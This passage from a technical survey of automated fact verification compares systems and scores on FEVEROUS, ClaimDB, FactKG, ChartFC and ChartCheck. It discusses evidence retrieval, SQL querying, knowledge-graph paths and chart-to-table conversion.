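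The score of zero is fair in that case. It would be less fair if the system had found the pen names on another page that no annotator had marked. Aly and colleagues knew the annotation was incomplete, so they allowed up to three alternative evidence sets per claim and did not penalise irrelevant evidence. Two annotators often chose different evidence, however, so some good answers probably still score zero.

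The first system that Aly and colleagues built found five pages by matching names and words, took the best sentences and tables from them, selected table cells, and passed the sentences and cells to RoBERTa for a verdict. It scored 18 percent on the test set and found a complete evidence set for 29 percent of claims. When they gave the same verdict model the annotated evidence, its F1 was 0.89 on supported claims and 0.87 on refuted ones. The system's main difficulty was therefore finding the evidence, but the verdict model was also poor at recognising insufficient evidence, with an F1 of only 0.34 on "not enough information".

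### Better scores, mostly from better search

*Fact Extraction and VERification Over Unstructured and Structured information (FEVEROUS) Shared Task* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on the dataset that twelve teams entered in July 2021. The winner scored 27 percent overall, with 35 percent on claims that needed only text and 22 percent on those that needed text and tables together. On claims that needed only tables, the runner-up scored 33 percent and the winner 23. The runner-up's designers had added hints to the input about the numbers and how they compared.

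Neither of these systems ever predicted "not enough information", so they could not score on the 19 percent of test claims with that label. This was still a reasonable choice, because only 3 percent of the training claims have the label and FEVEROUS, unlike FEVER, requires evidence for it too.

The highest published score on the test set appears to be 47.1 percent, reported in *Evidence Retrieval for Fact Verification using Multi-stage Reranking* (Malviya and Katsigiannis, 2024). The system, M-ReRank, collects 150 pages by matching words and then re-sorts them several times. The later rounds compare the pages with one another as well as with the claim, because a page that looks unpromising on its own can supply a missing link. M-ReRank applies the same idea to sentences and tables.

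| System | Year | Label accuracy | Complete evidence found | FEVEROUS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2021 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 17.7 |
| Contest winner | 2021 | 56.1 | 42.6 | 27.0 |
| DCUF | 2022 | 63.2 | 44.1 | 34.0 |
| UnifEE | 2023 | 65.0 | 53.9 | 41.5 |
| SEE-ST | 2023 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 44.8 |
| M-ReRank | 2024 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 47.1 |

M-ReRank uses DCUF's method for reaching the verdict, so the two systems differ mainly in how they search for evidence. M-ReRank found complete evidence for nearly 20 percent more of the claims, which raised the score by 13 points but label accuracy by only two.

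Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, separated the two effects. They trained four copies of DeBERTa to give verdicts and ran them on the 7,890 development claims, once with the evidence that DCUF had found and once with UnifEE's. They then scored the verdicts from one run with the evidence from the other.

| | Scored with DCUF's evidence | Scored with UnifEE's evidence |
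|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reached from DCUF's evidence | 32.4 | 40.3 |
| Verdicts reached from UnifEE's evidence | 32.9 | 42.0 |

Switching both the evidence and the verdicts to UnifEE's raised the score by 9.6 points. Submitting UnifEE's evidence with the old verdicts, which the models had reached without seeing that evidence, accounted for 7.9 of those points. If the verdicts are replaced first, the evidence accounts for 9.1 points. Label accuracy rose by two points. The exact split may not hold for other systems, particularly since these models never answered "not enough information". Still, a higher FEVEROUS score mostly reflects better search and is weak evidence that a system reasons better over what it finds.

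### ClaimDB: when the evidence is too large to read

In FEVEROUS, a system must find a small amount of evidence in a very large collection. ClaimDB, released by Theologitis and colleagues in January 2026, gives the system the right database, but the answer may depend on a large part of it. The 80 databases cover subjects from Chicago crime reports to Formula 1. The average claim comes with 11 tables, which as text would be about 110 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Theologitis and colleagues cite maximum inputs of 1 to 2 million tokens for commercial models. A few very large databases push up the average, but more than half of the 80 are still too big to read in full.

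Even if a whole database fit in a model's context window, reading it would be a poor way to add up a million numbers. A database program can return the exact total as a single figure. The model has to write the right SQL query, run it and compare the result with the claim.

The claims come from BIRD, an earlier benchmark that pairs about 11,000 questions about databases with SQL queries written by people. Theologitis and colleagues turned these into claims in four steps:

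1. They kept a query only if it sorted rows, computed something such as a count or an average, made calculations across groups of rows, or joined at least three tables. A query listing the five-star businesses in Arizona failed this test. One counting the inspections by a certain Lisa Tillman that ended in "Out of Business" passed. They also dropped queries that returned more than ten rows, which left about 6,500.
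2. They ran each query to get the correct answer, and then had no further use for the query.
3. They gave the question and answer to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and asked it for claims that agreed with the answer and claims that conflicted with it. For claims that the data could not settle, GPT-5 also saw the names of the database's tables and columns.
4. Three smaller models from other companies judged every claim. A single objection was enough to discard it, and about 14 percent of the claims went.

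A query can pass the filter without heavy computation. One that passed joins three tables but only looks up the films tagged with the keyword "extremis". GPT-5 probably introduced few labelling errors, since it only had to restate or contradict a known answer. Theologitis and colleagues found no wrong labels in a sample of 150 claims, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2 percent. But neither GPT-5 nor the judges could detect a mistake in the original query. If a question concerned Seattle and its query looked up Portland, every claim made from it would be based on the wrong data. The test claims therefore come from a part of BIRD that other researchers had cleaned.

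The two test sets have about 1,000 claims each, and the three labels are equally common in both. One set's labels are hidden. To keep undecidable claims from being too easy to spot, Theologitis and colleagues used ones about matters outside the database only if they were close to its subject. A claim that crimes in central Chicago disproportionately involve tourists is close enough, since a crime database might well record who the victims were. A claim that the district's police commander has a law degree from Illinois is too far from the subject.

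### From a claim to a query

One supported claim is that the five Californian cities with the lowest school enrolment are Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom. A system first asks the database which tables and columns it has. Suppose that one table lists the schools with their cities and another gives the number of pupils at each school. With simplified names, the query could then be:

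```
SELECT schools.city, SUM(enrolment.pupils) AS total
FROM schools
JOIN enrolment ON schools.id = enrolment.school_id
GROUP BY schools.city
ORDER BY total
LIMIT 5
```

JOIN matches each school to its pupil count. GROUP BY and SUM add up the pupils in each city, ORDER BY sorts the cities from the smallest total to the largest, and LIMIT keeps the first five. If these are the five cities in the claim, the claim is labelled "supported". The same query refutes another claim in the dataset, that the three cities with the lowest enrolment are Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler.

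A small mistake in the query can change the result without causing an error message. A query that sorted the schools without grouping them would return the cities with the smallest single schools, which could include a large city with one tiny school. The wording can also mislead. The original question was about grades 1 through 12, while GPT-5's claim uses "K-12", which normally includes kindergarten, so a careful system might add up a different column from the one used for the label.

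### Results for 30 models

Theologitis and colleagues gave each of 30 models a single tool, which ran any SQL query the model wrote and could be used up to 20 times per claim. Seventeen models scored below 55 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The best, GPT-5-mini, scored 82.7 percent. It scored only 36.7 percent without the database, so it was not answering from memory.

The table gives the overall accuracy of five of the models and the share of claims they got right for each label.

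| Model | All claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7 | 75.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1 | 79.9 | 93.4 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 94.0 |

These scores are not a guide to the best systems of late 2026, because all 30 models date from 2025 or earlier. The open models had fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the commercial ones were their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. Larger models did only modestly better.

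The strongest models rarely wrote SQL that failed to run. GPT-5-mini's queries ran successfully 93 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99 percent, and failed queries were no more common on claims the models got wrong than on those they got right. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that the models went wrong in deciding what to compute. The better models typically used the SQL tool four to eight times per claim. Some weaker ones answered without looking at the data, despite being told to use the tool. In long sessions, a single careless query could add hundreds of thousands of tokens to a model's context.

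The scores on refuted claims overstate how well the top three models check claims. GPT-5-mini got 95 percent of refuted claims right, but it also called more than a fifth of the supported claims refuted. Faulty queries would produce this pattern, because a query that computes the wrong thing usually returns a number that differs from the one in the claim. The model then calls the claim refuted whether it is true or false, and is correct by luck when it is false. Spurious programs on TabFact benefited from the same kind of luck.

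### Failing to abstain

When the data cannot settle a claim, a system should abstain by answering "not enough information". GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never abstained when the database held the answer, but they often gave a verdict when it did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 32 percent of the undecidable claims "supported" or "refuted".

Qwen3-8B abstained far too often. It recognised 94 percent of the undecidable claims, but fewer than half of its abstentions were correct. It may have abstained when its search failed, even though the database held the answer. Only a good search can distinguish an answer that is missing from one that was not found, so correct abstention depends on the same skill as the other two labels.

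Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a second version of their TabFact system that could label each retrieved table irrelevant. It was better at detecting when the right table was missing from the five retrieved, but its accuracy on the claims was 73.7 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the version that always had to choose a table.

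## How are claims checked against a knowledge graph?

Checking a claim against a knowledge graph mostly involves finding and connecting the right triples. It usually takes little arithmetic, whereas most ClaimDB claims require a model to compute something.

FactKG, which Kim and colleagues released in 2023, is the main benchmark for this task. They built its 108,674 claims from the single-sentence texts in WebNLG, a collection of short texts that put small sets of DBpedia triples into words. Each sentence came with its triples, so they knew which facts supported it without manual labeling.

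### Five types of claim

The claims fall into five types, which differ in what the graph must contain. Kim and colleagues illustrate all five with the cruise ship AIDAstella and its builder, Meyer Werft. In the table, x stands for something the claim does not name.

| Type | Claim | Triples that decide the label |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. | Supported by (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, Meyer Werft) |
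| Conjunction | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. | Supported by the same triple together with (AIDAstella, shipOperator, AIDA Cruises) |
| Existence | Meyer Werft had a parent company. | Supported by (Meyer Werft, parentCompany, x), whatever x is |
| Multi-hop | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. | Supported by (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, x) and (x, location, Papenburg), with the same x in both |
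| Negation | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg. | Refuted by (AIDAstella, shipBuilder, Meyer Werft) and (Meyer Werft, location, Papenburg) |

About a third of the claims are conjunctions and a quarter are multi-hop. To make a multi-hop claim, Kim and colleagues took a conjunction and replaced one of its names with a type, so that "Meyer Werft" became "a company". DBpedia often lists several types for the same thing, so they used GPT-2, an early language model, to pick the one that made the most natural sentence. Existence claims come from templates and use only 22 relations, because many others produced unnatural sentences, such as "Meyer Werft had a location."

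FactKG's rules for negation can produce odd labels. One example replaces Meyer Werft with Samsung and adds "not", giving "AIDAstella was not built by Samsung in Papenburg." Most readers would call this true, since Samsung didn't build the ship. Kim and colleagues label it refuted because the "not" applies only to the building, and the claim still implies that Samsung is in Papenburg, which is false. A system trained on FactKG can learn this convention, but a language model that relies on ordinary English will probably be marked wrong on such claims.

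### Making refuted and conversational claims

Kim and colleagues made most refuted claims by replacing an entity in a supported claim with another entity of the same type. For some one-hop claims, they replaced the relation instead, for example changing a player's current team to a former team. For existence claims, they kept the entity and chose a different relation.

Replacing an entity at random can leave a claim true. "The White House is in Washington, D.C." is still true if "America" replaces "Washington, D.C." Two filters reduced this risk. The new entity had to be more than four steps away in DBpedia from every entity in the original claim, and a language model trained to compare sentences had to classify the old and new claims as contradictory in either order. Two graduate students then reviewed 1,000 altered claims and agreed that 99.4 percent were refuted.

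The four-step filter makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the claims easier to check. People who get a fact wrong often name something close to the truth, such as another German shipyard instead of Meyer Werft. The filter would probably exclude that shipyard, because the country they share is likely to put the two within four steps of each other. A system may therefore recognise many refuted claims only because no short path connects the names in them.

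Around 60 percent of the claims are conversational rewrites by a language model, which turned "Obama was president." into "Have you heard about Obama? He was president!" The model wrote 500 versions of each claim, and automatic filters rejected those that lost a name, changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original. An average of 41 versions per claim remained, and Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the most conversational. Three graduate students then checked the rewrites in the test set. At least two of them found important information missing from 9.8 percent of these rewrites. A rewrite was kept only if at least two students agreed that it preserved every fact.

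Another 9,424 claims use fixed phrases. "I realized that" leaves the label unchanged, while "I wish that" reverses it, because people usually wish for things that have not happened. Some of these claims are questions that take a fact for granted, such as "When was Messi in Barcelona?"

### Predicting a path through the graph

FactKG comes with a list of the DBpedia entities that each claim names, so a system does not have to work out, for example, which Cambridge a claim means. For their own system, Kim and colleagues adapted GEAR, which other researchers had designed for text evidence. It checks the claim about a company in Papenburg as follows:

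1. A BERT model reads the claim with one of its entities, AIDAstella, and predicts which relations matter. Here it should choose shipBuilder and location.
2. Another BERT model predicts how many steps to take from that entity, which is two in this case.
3. The system follows the predicted relations through the graph. If a path reaches another entity named in the claim, here Papenburg, the path becomes evidence. If none does, the system picks one of the paths at random.
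4. It writes the paths out as text, reads each one alongside the claim, combines the results and returns a label.

The system labelled 77.65 percent of the test claims correctly, but only 68.84 percent of the multi-hop ones. An early mistake is hard to correct, because if the system misses the location relation, the later steps have no information about where the shipyard is. The system can also fail when a claim doesn't name an entity, as in the claim that J. V. Jones wrote a book with the library catalogue number 51969173. The system followed a path from Jones to the novel *A Cavern of Black Ice*, which has a different number, and mislabelled the claim. Jones may well have written another book with the right number.

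### Reading every nearby triple

*Fact or Fiction?* (Opsahl, 2024) replaced the prediction steps with fixed rules for choosing triples. The "direct" rule keeps a triple only if the claim names both its subject and its object. The "contextual" rule also keeps a triple if the claim names one of its entities and its relation. The "single-step" rule keeps every triple that contains an entity named in the claim. For each rule, Opsahl appended the chosen triples to the claim and trained BERT to predict the label.

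| System | One-hop | Conjunction | Existence | Multi-hop | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR, predicted paths | 83.2 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| BERT, direct | 80.2 | 83.3 | 59.1 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| BERT, contextual | 81.2 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| BERT, single-step | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 80.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

The simplest rule was the most accurate by a wide margin, at 93.49 percent overall. Training took 10 hours on one graphics card, compared with two to three days for GEAR on a newer one.

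The stricter rules often discard the evidence that would settle a claim. Suppose the claim is that Samsung built the AIDAstella. No triple connects the two, so the direct rule retrieves nothing, and BERT has to classify the claim from its wording alone. The single-step rule retrieves the triple that gives Meyer Werft as the builder, which contradicts the claim. Only 49 percent of the claims Opsahl used for training and tuning had any direct triples. The effect is clearest for existence claims, which usually name only one entity and so contain no pair for the direct rule to match. Accuracy on these claims is 59 percent with the direct rule and 97 percent with the single-step rule.

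The extra triples help only if the model can ignore the irrelevant ones, which BERT could learn to do from about 86,000 training claims. Opsahl also gave the single-step triples to a graph neural network, which passes information between connected entities. It scored only 78.08 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network read the names in the graph with a version of BERT that had not been trained for the task. But Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness found a similar difference in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*. BERT scored 92.68 percent on triples written out as text, while graph networks levelled off at about 70 percent. On FactKG, understanding the words in the triples seems to matter more than modelling the structure of the graph.

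Opsahl's search was also easier than a search over all of DBpedia, because FactKG supplies a smaller version of the graph with only the relevant entries. The wording of the claims must account for some of the accuracy, since BERT scored 69 percent without any triples.

### Why multi-hop claims stayed at 80 percent

Multi-hop claims make up a fifth of the test set but account for more than 60 percent of the single-step system's errors. Opsahl suggests that larger subgraphs might help, because the single-step rule stops at the immediate neighbours of a named entity.

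This explains only some of the errors. In the Papenburg claim, the triple about the builder contains AIDAstella and the triple about the location contains Papenburg, so the single-step rule finds both. In a chain of three triples, the middle one contains neither name, so the rule misses it. Refuted claims can lose evidence even with a chain of two. If the claim placed Meyer Werft in New York, the triple with the company's real location would contain neither AIDAstella nor New York, and the rule would miss it. BERT would then have to detect that Meyer Werft is absent from the triples about New York, and there could be a great many of those.

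BERT recognised 77 percent of the supported multi-hop claims, and its precision and recall imply that it got about 85 percent of the refuted ones right. Refuted claims should have been harder if missing evidence were the main problem. BERT probably often had both triples but failed to connect them, because the claim never names the entity they share.

### Large language models on FactKG

Large language models can attempt FactKG with little or no training on it. *KG-GPT* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to split a claim into parts that each correspond to one triple, choose relations for each part from a list, and judge the claim from the triples retrieved. It scored 72.68 percent with 12 worked examples for each step and 59.53 percent with four. Of 100 sampled errors, 44 came from the verdict, 39 from splitting the claim and 17 from retrieving triples.

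*FactGenius* (Gautam, 2024) uses Llama 3 only to choose relations. The system compares each suggested relation with the names in the graph and accepts close matches, because Llama 3 can misspell a relation or invent one. RoBERTa, trained on FactKG, then classifies the claim using the triples. This scored 85 percent, compared with 68 percent when Llama 3 gave the verdict instead of RoBERTa. Most of FactGenius's errors were on supported claims, 23 percent of which it labeled refuted.

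Pham, Nguyen and Bui (2025), in *ClaimPKG*, dropped the list of entities that other systems receive. A small language model, trained for the purpose, rewrites the claim as triples. It can write only entity names that exist in DBpedia, and it marks anything unnamed as unknown. For the Papenburg claim, this could give (AIDAstella, built by, unknown) and (unknown, located in, Papenburg). The system then scores each candidate x for the unknown entity:

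score(x) = the sum of sim(r, r′) over all the links between x and the named entities.

Here r is the relation in the rewritten claim, r′ is the relation in the graph, and sim measures how close they are in meaning. Meyer Werft would score well because it has a suitable link to both AIDAstella and Papenburg. A larger model then uses the best triples to reach a verdict. The average score across the five types was 85.22 percent on a sample of 2,000 test claims. Removing the search for unknown entities lowered the score of a version with a different large model from 84.64 to 65.08 percent. Pham and colleagues examined 200 errors and attributed 57 to failed retrieval and 143 to faulty reasoning by the large model.

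Hao and Wu (2025), in *Fact Verification on Knowledge Graph via Programmatic Graph Reasoning*, had a language model write a program that searches the graph. Their system, PGR, scored 86.82 percent. The program fails if it uses a relation name that doesn't fit the graph. In an example from *DARE*, PGR failed on the claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages spoken, because it could not match "from" to the right path.

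DARE avoids this by starting from triples already in the graph. It collects every triple around the named entities and uses Qwen3-8B to select the relevant ones. The model then generates an argument that the claim is true and another that it is false, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. If the two sides' highest confidences so far differ by less than 0.5, the system moves one step further into the graph and tries again, up to five times. For the Boogaard claim, the first round retrieved his birthplace, Canada, but nothing about languages, and the confidences were 0.55 and 0.45. The second round retrieved the triple about French, and the confidences changed to 0.95 and 0.10.

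| System | Model that gives the verdict | One-hop | Conjunction | Existence | Multi-hop | Negation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-GPT, later test | GPT-4o | 90.3 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 59.8 | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| FactGenius | RoBERTa | 89 | 85 | 95 | 75 | 87 | 85 |
| ClaimPKG | Qwen2.5-72B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| PGR | GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.1 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 86.8 |
| DARE | Qwen3-8B | 94.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 88.1 |

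*DARE* (September 2026) describes its result as state of the art, but its comparison leaves out Opsahl's 2024 BERT model, which is much smaller and scored five points higher. Training probably explains much of the difference. DARE's model lost 16 points of accuracy when it received all the nearby triples without filtering, whereas BERT, which had learned from thousands of examples what to ignore, was most accurate when given all of them.

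DARE's instructions also tell the model to use its own knowledge when the triples are irrelevant. This may raise the score, but a correct label might not come from the graph.

Training on FactKG may not help much with other kinds of claim. *Extending First-Order Logic for Factual Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Hao and Wu, 2026) found that earlier methods did worse on such claims in Fact-FOLX-KG, a newer benchmark that also includes counting and comparing. In the tests in *DARE*, PGR with GPT-4o got 94 percent of the claims without quantifiers (words such as "all" or "some") right, but only 45 percent overall. DARE scored 79 percent and a BERT model trained with evidence scored 70 percent.

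### When a triple is missing

All these scores depend on how FactKG treats gaps in the graph. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the graph counts as false, while under the open-world assumption it could be true or false. Because FactKG has only two labels, it had to treat many gaps as refutations.

Treating a claim as refuted because the graph doesn't contain it is reasonable for some relations. A ship normally has one builder, so a triple that names Meyer Werft is good evidence against a claim that Samsung built the ship. But an actor can win several awards, so a triple that records one of them is no evidence against a claim about another. The problem is clearest for existence claims. If DBpedia lists no children for a politician, no triple can contradict the claim that she had a child, and a "refuted" label rests entirely on the missing entry. Opsahl's 97 percent on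 existence claims therefore shows that BERT can detect whether DBpedia records something, but not that it can detect whether the claim is true.

A missing link in the graph can also support a claim. One of Kim and colleagues' examples is "AIDAstella was built by a company, not in New York." Their procedure looks for a builder with no location link to New York, so a shipyard in New York would pass if the graph lacked its location.

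Pham and colleagues also tested ClaimPKG on FEVEROUS and on HoVer, another benchmark based on Wikipedia, using DBpedia as evidence. The system labeled only 12.5 to 15.7 percent of the claims as supported, although more than half of the claims in FEVEROUS are. They attributed this to DBpedia's limited coverage. Because a "refuted" verdict could mean either that the system had failed or that DBpedia lacked the fact, they measured accuracy only on the claims that the system labeled as supported. On these claims, the version with Llama was right 83.8 percent of the time on FEVEROUS, compared with 81.1 percent for a Llama model without the graph.

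Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, criticise FactKG and ClaimPKG for assuming that the evidence must be in the graph. Their system searches a graph first and, if it finds too little, searches the web and converts the results into triples. They report that it beat several earlier fact-checking systems by more than five points on other benchmarks. Adding a web search is closer to how a journalist would work, but it makes the verdict depend on the quality of the web pages as well as the graph.

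### Outdated and wrong triples

A triple in the graph can also be out of date. WebNLG used the October 2015 version of DBpedia, so FactKG's labels reflect that year. One FactKG template produces a question about when Elizabeth II was a leader of Alderney, one of the Channel Islands. A claim that she is Alderney's leader now would match the 2015 graph, although she died in 2022.

Other triples were wrong from the start. An example in *FactGenius* is the claim that the asteroid 1097 Vicia has a mass of 4.1 kilograms. The graph lists the mass as 9.8, which can't be right either if the unit is kilograms. The extraction from Wikipedia probably lost a power of ten. "Refuted" is the correct label, but anyone who used the triple to correct the claim would introduce another wrong figure.

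In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) examined about 600,000 triples from recent versions of DBpedia. They compared the types of each subject and object with the types expected for the relation. The triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad) fails this test because a city is not an occupation. Between 15 and 18 percent of the triples failed, depending on how the researchers chose the entities, and a third to a half passed. For the rest, DBpedia did not specify enough types to decide.

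The 15 to 18 percent figure doesn't measure how much of DBpedia is false, because a correct triple can fail when the definition of its relation is too narrow. For example, a triple that gives Albert Einstein's academic discipline as physics fails because DBpedia defines that relation only for journals. A false triple can also pass, for example if it names the wrong city as somebody's birthplace. The figure also doesn't apply directly to FactKG, which uses an older version of the graph and takes its claims from triples that somebody had already put into a sentence. Systems that read every triple around an entity are more exposed to these errors, because they take in many triples that nobody has checked by putting them into a sentence.

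Researchers also use text to check the graph itself. In *AgentKGV*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that automatically built graphs inevitably contain errors from unreliable sources and faulty extraction. In their system, a language model searches documents for evidence about a triple and rewrites the query when the documents and the graph use different wording. Training the model to avoid unnecessary searches cut the average number of searches from 3.24 to 1.63 without reducing accuracy.

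## How are claims checked against charts, and are charts harder than tables?

Unlike a table or knowledge graph, a chart often requires the reader to estimate values, so claims should be harder to check against charts. Scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how much harder, because chart and table benchmarks use different claims.

### Checking one claim against a bar chart

Suppose the invented ferry company publishes a bar chart of the passengers it carried last year. Each of its three ferries has a dark blue bar for summer and a light blue bar for winter, as shown in the legend. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 80,000 passengers, with a gridline every 20,000. The bars have no numbers on them. The claim is "The Birch carried more than twice as many passengers in summer as in winter."

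1. Find the series. The legend links "summer" to dark blue and "winter" to light blue, so the claim concerns the two bars above the word "Birch".
2. Read the values. The gridlines are 50 pixels apart, so each pixel stands for 400 passengers. The dark bar is 155 pixels tall, which makes 62,000 passengers. The light bar is 75 pixels tall, which makes 30,000.
3. Compare. Twice 30,000 is 60,000, and 62,000 is more than that.
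4. Decide. The chart supports the claim.

Confusing the two colours in the first step would reverse the comparison. A small error in the second step could also change the label. If the system measures the light bar as 80 pixels tall instead of 75, it gets 32,000 passengers for winter, and the summer figure of 62,000 is less than twice that. A person reading the chart by eye might reasonably say the claim is too close to call. How precisely a system has to read a chart therefore depends on the claim. The same error wouldn't matter if the claim were only that the Birch carried more passengers in summer than in winter.

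### Converting the chart to a table

One way to automate these steps is to split them between two models. The first converts the chart to a table, and the second, which sees only text, checks the claim against the table. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DePlot*, introduced the converter that researchers used for both ChartCheck and ClimateViz. It is a fairly small neural network that takes the image and writes out the table from left to right, with vertical bars between the cells. Its training data paired charts with their known tables. Two thirds of the pairs were artificial and the rest came from websites such as Statista and Our World in Data. For the ferry chart, the output should look like this, in thousands of passengers:

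| Ferry | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 41 | 22 |
| Birch | 62 | 30 |
| Cedar | 55 | 35 |

Once a chart has been converted to a table, any method that works on TabFact can be used on it. This was attractive in 2022 because language models reasoned much better over text than chart models did over images. On questions that people had written about charts, DePlot combined with large language models answered 67.6 percent correctly after seeing one worked example. MatCha, which reads the chart image directly, answered 38.2 percent correctly after training on thousands of examples.

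Liu and colleagues score a conversion by matching each entry in the output to an entry in the true table. An entry consists of a row heading, a column heading and a value. The similarity of two entries is

similarity = (1 − d) × (1 − |p − t| / |t|),

where d is the difference between the headings (0 if they are identical), p is the value in the output and t is the true value. Differences beyond a set limit count as complete mismatches. DePlot scored 94.2 percent on a large set of artificial charts. Even a score that high leaves room for wrong verdicts. If DePlot read the Birch's summer figure as 58 instead of 62, that entry would score 1 − 4/62, or about 94 percent. But 58 is less than twice 30, so the second model would label the claim "refuted".

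Unfamiliar charts are harder to convert. DePlot scored 78 percent on ten charts from a website that had not contributed to its training data. Text near the chart, such as a note on its source, could cause errors, and DePlot did poorly when arrows connected labels to bars or slices.

Converting a chart to a table also discards anything the table does not record, including colour. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the question is whether the average of the bars for "identity theft" is greater than the highest grey bar. The table did not record which bars were grey. One language model picked a light blue bar and got the right answer by luck, while another picked a different wrong bar and answered incorrectly.

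### Giving the image to a multimodal model

The alternative is to give the chart and the claim to one multimodal model. This avoids losing information in a conversion to a table, so the model can in principle use the colours, the shading and the shape of a line. But misreadings are harder to find, because the model does not have to produce a table to compare with the chart.

Fine detail can still disappear if the image is too small. Liu and colleagues trained PaLI, a model with 17 billion parameters, to write out tables from charts at two image resolutions. It scored 24.8 percent at a resolution of 224 and 74.9 percent at 588.

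A model may read the numbers printed on a chart and do little measuring, even when the image is sharp. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension*, removed the printed values from a set of charts and asked GPT-4V and Gemini the same questions again. Accuracy fell sharply, and GPT-4V often declined to answer. Both models did better when a bar ended level with a number on the axis than when they had to estimate a value between two numbers. Newer models may well measure better, but a benchmark in which half the charts print their values, as in ChartCheck, partly tests how well a model reads text.

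### ChartFC: bar charts drawn from TabFact

ChartFC was the first dataset for checking claims against charts. Akhtar and colleagues started with labelled claims from TabFact. A program matched the words in each claim to the columns and cells of its table, and kept the claim only if it involved at most two columns and 20 rows. Plotting software then drew those columns as a bar chart. The bars are horizontal or vertical and green, blue or pink, and the background varies slightly.

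This took little work, but the program sometimes left out a column that the claim needed. Akhtar and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and could verify 92 of them from the chart. Of the rest, six had charts that lacked a necessary column and two had the wrong label in TabFact. A perfect reader who guessed on the six and disagreed with the two wrong labels would score about 95 percent. The paper does not report human accuracy.

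ChartBERT, the system introduced with the benchmark, uses text recognition software to find the words and numbers in the chart image. It arranges them into rough sentences, such as "athlete is usain bolt when rank is 1", and passes these to a version of BERT that also receives the position of each piece of text. None of these steps measures the length of a bar, which may be one reason its score of 63.8 percent was not far above the score for always answering "supported".

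Akhtar and colleagues also tried 75 combinations of image model, language model and method of joining the two. The highest score was 60.1 percent when the systems were given the image and the claim, and 62.7 percent when they were also given the recognised text. The researchers then checked another of these systems for errors on 100 claims. It was right on 33 of the 51 claims that required looking up a value, half of those requiring a comparison, and 38 percent of those requiring a calculation.

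ChartFC also gave an early hint that charts are harder than tables. To check that the reduced tables were usable, Akhtar and colleagues ran Table-BERT on them. It scored 69.3 percent, five and a half points more than ChartBERT scored on charts of the same data. The two systems differ in other ways, so the charts may not account for the whole gap.

Models tested in 2024 did only somewhat better than ChartBERT, which had an F1 score of 61.1. Islam and colleagues report F1 scores of 69.6 for GPT-4V, 66.8 for Microsoft's small open model Phi-3, 65.8 for Gemini and 61.4 for Claude 3 Haiku, none of which had been trained on ChartFC.

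### ChartCheck: charts from the web

ChartFC's charts are much tidier than those people find online. They are all bar charts in a few styles, and workers wrote the claims while looking at a table. For ChartCheck, Akhtar and colleagues collected 2,498 charts from Wikimedia Commons, many of them made by amateurs. The collection included line graphs, pie charts and three-dimensional pie charts. Crowd workers removed charts that were unreadable, not in English or missing crucial information, which left 1,684.

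Other workers wrote two claims for a chart, one supported and one refuted, and explained each label in a sentence or two. Automatic checks rejected claims with vague words such as "perhaps", as well as refuted claims that only negated the supported one. A third group corrected the labels and explanations. Finally, postgraduate students reviewed all the test claims and made the simplest ones harder.

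One supported claim is that López Obrador's share of the vote decreased as the count went on in Mexico's 2006 presidential election. The chart is a line graph of each candidate's share against the percentage of polling stations counted, and the explanation is that his line generally slopes downward. A system needs the legend to find the right line, but it does not need to read any exact values.

ChartCheck has two test sets. The first can include charts that also appear in the training data with other claims. The second has 981 claims about 151 charts that appear nowhere else in the dataset, so a system cannot benefit from having trained on the same charts.

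| System | First test set | Second test set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePlot, then DeBERTa | 75.0 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4V reading the image, no examples | 73.8 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| DePlot, then FlanT5 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| MatCha reading the image | 64.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| DePlot, then Tapas | 61.6 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| People | – | – | 95.7 |

Most systems scored one to three points lower on new charts, so familiarity with the charts explains little of their success. The choice of language model mattered more. With the same tables from DePlot, DeBERTa scored 13 points higher than Tapas, although Tapas was designed for tables. The best systems from the two approaches scored almost the same, and both were more than 20 points below people.

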